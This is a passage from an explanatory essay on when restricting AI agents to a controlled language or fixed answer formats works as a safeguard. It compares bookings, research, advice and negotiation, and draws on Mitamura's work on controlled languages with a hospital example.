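| Bookings | Dates, prices, room types | Unusual requests |
| Open research | Dates, quantities, yes-or-no answers | Findings that nobody expected |
| Advice | A choice from a list of options | The reasons for it and the doubts about it |
| Negotiation | Offers and prices | New terms and arguments |

The first three tasks suit restriction well if a person handles the rest. Jacob and colleagues' calendar agent, for example, lost no performance. For open research and advice, most cases would be exceptions, so limiting the model's tools is a better safeguard than limiting its language. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) found a similar division in how much supervision models need. The models were generally reliable at well-defined decisions, such as classifying user requests, but more likely to produce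 unsupported or incomplete output when they had to combine several documents.

Abdelnabi and colleagues' converter worked well for booking travel, but it would work badly for negotiating a merger, because the parties may spend weeks inventing terms that no earlier deal contained.

Who writes the text also matters. Mitamura recommends controlled languages for organisations that write their own documents and send them to many readers, and considers them less suitable for unrestricted texts from many sources. The hospital's protocols fit this recommendation, since the hospital can train their few authors and one protocol may govern thousands of orders. Referral letters are less suitable because the hospital can't train the outside doctors who write them, so it has to translate each letter and check the translation.
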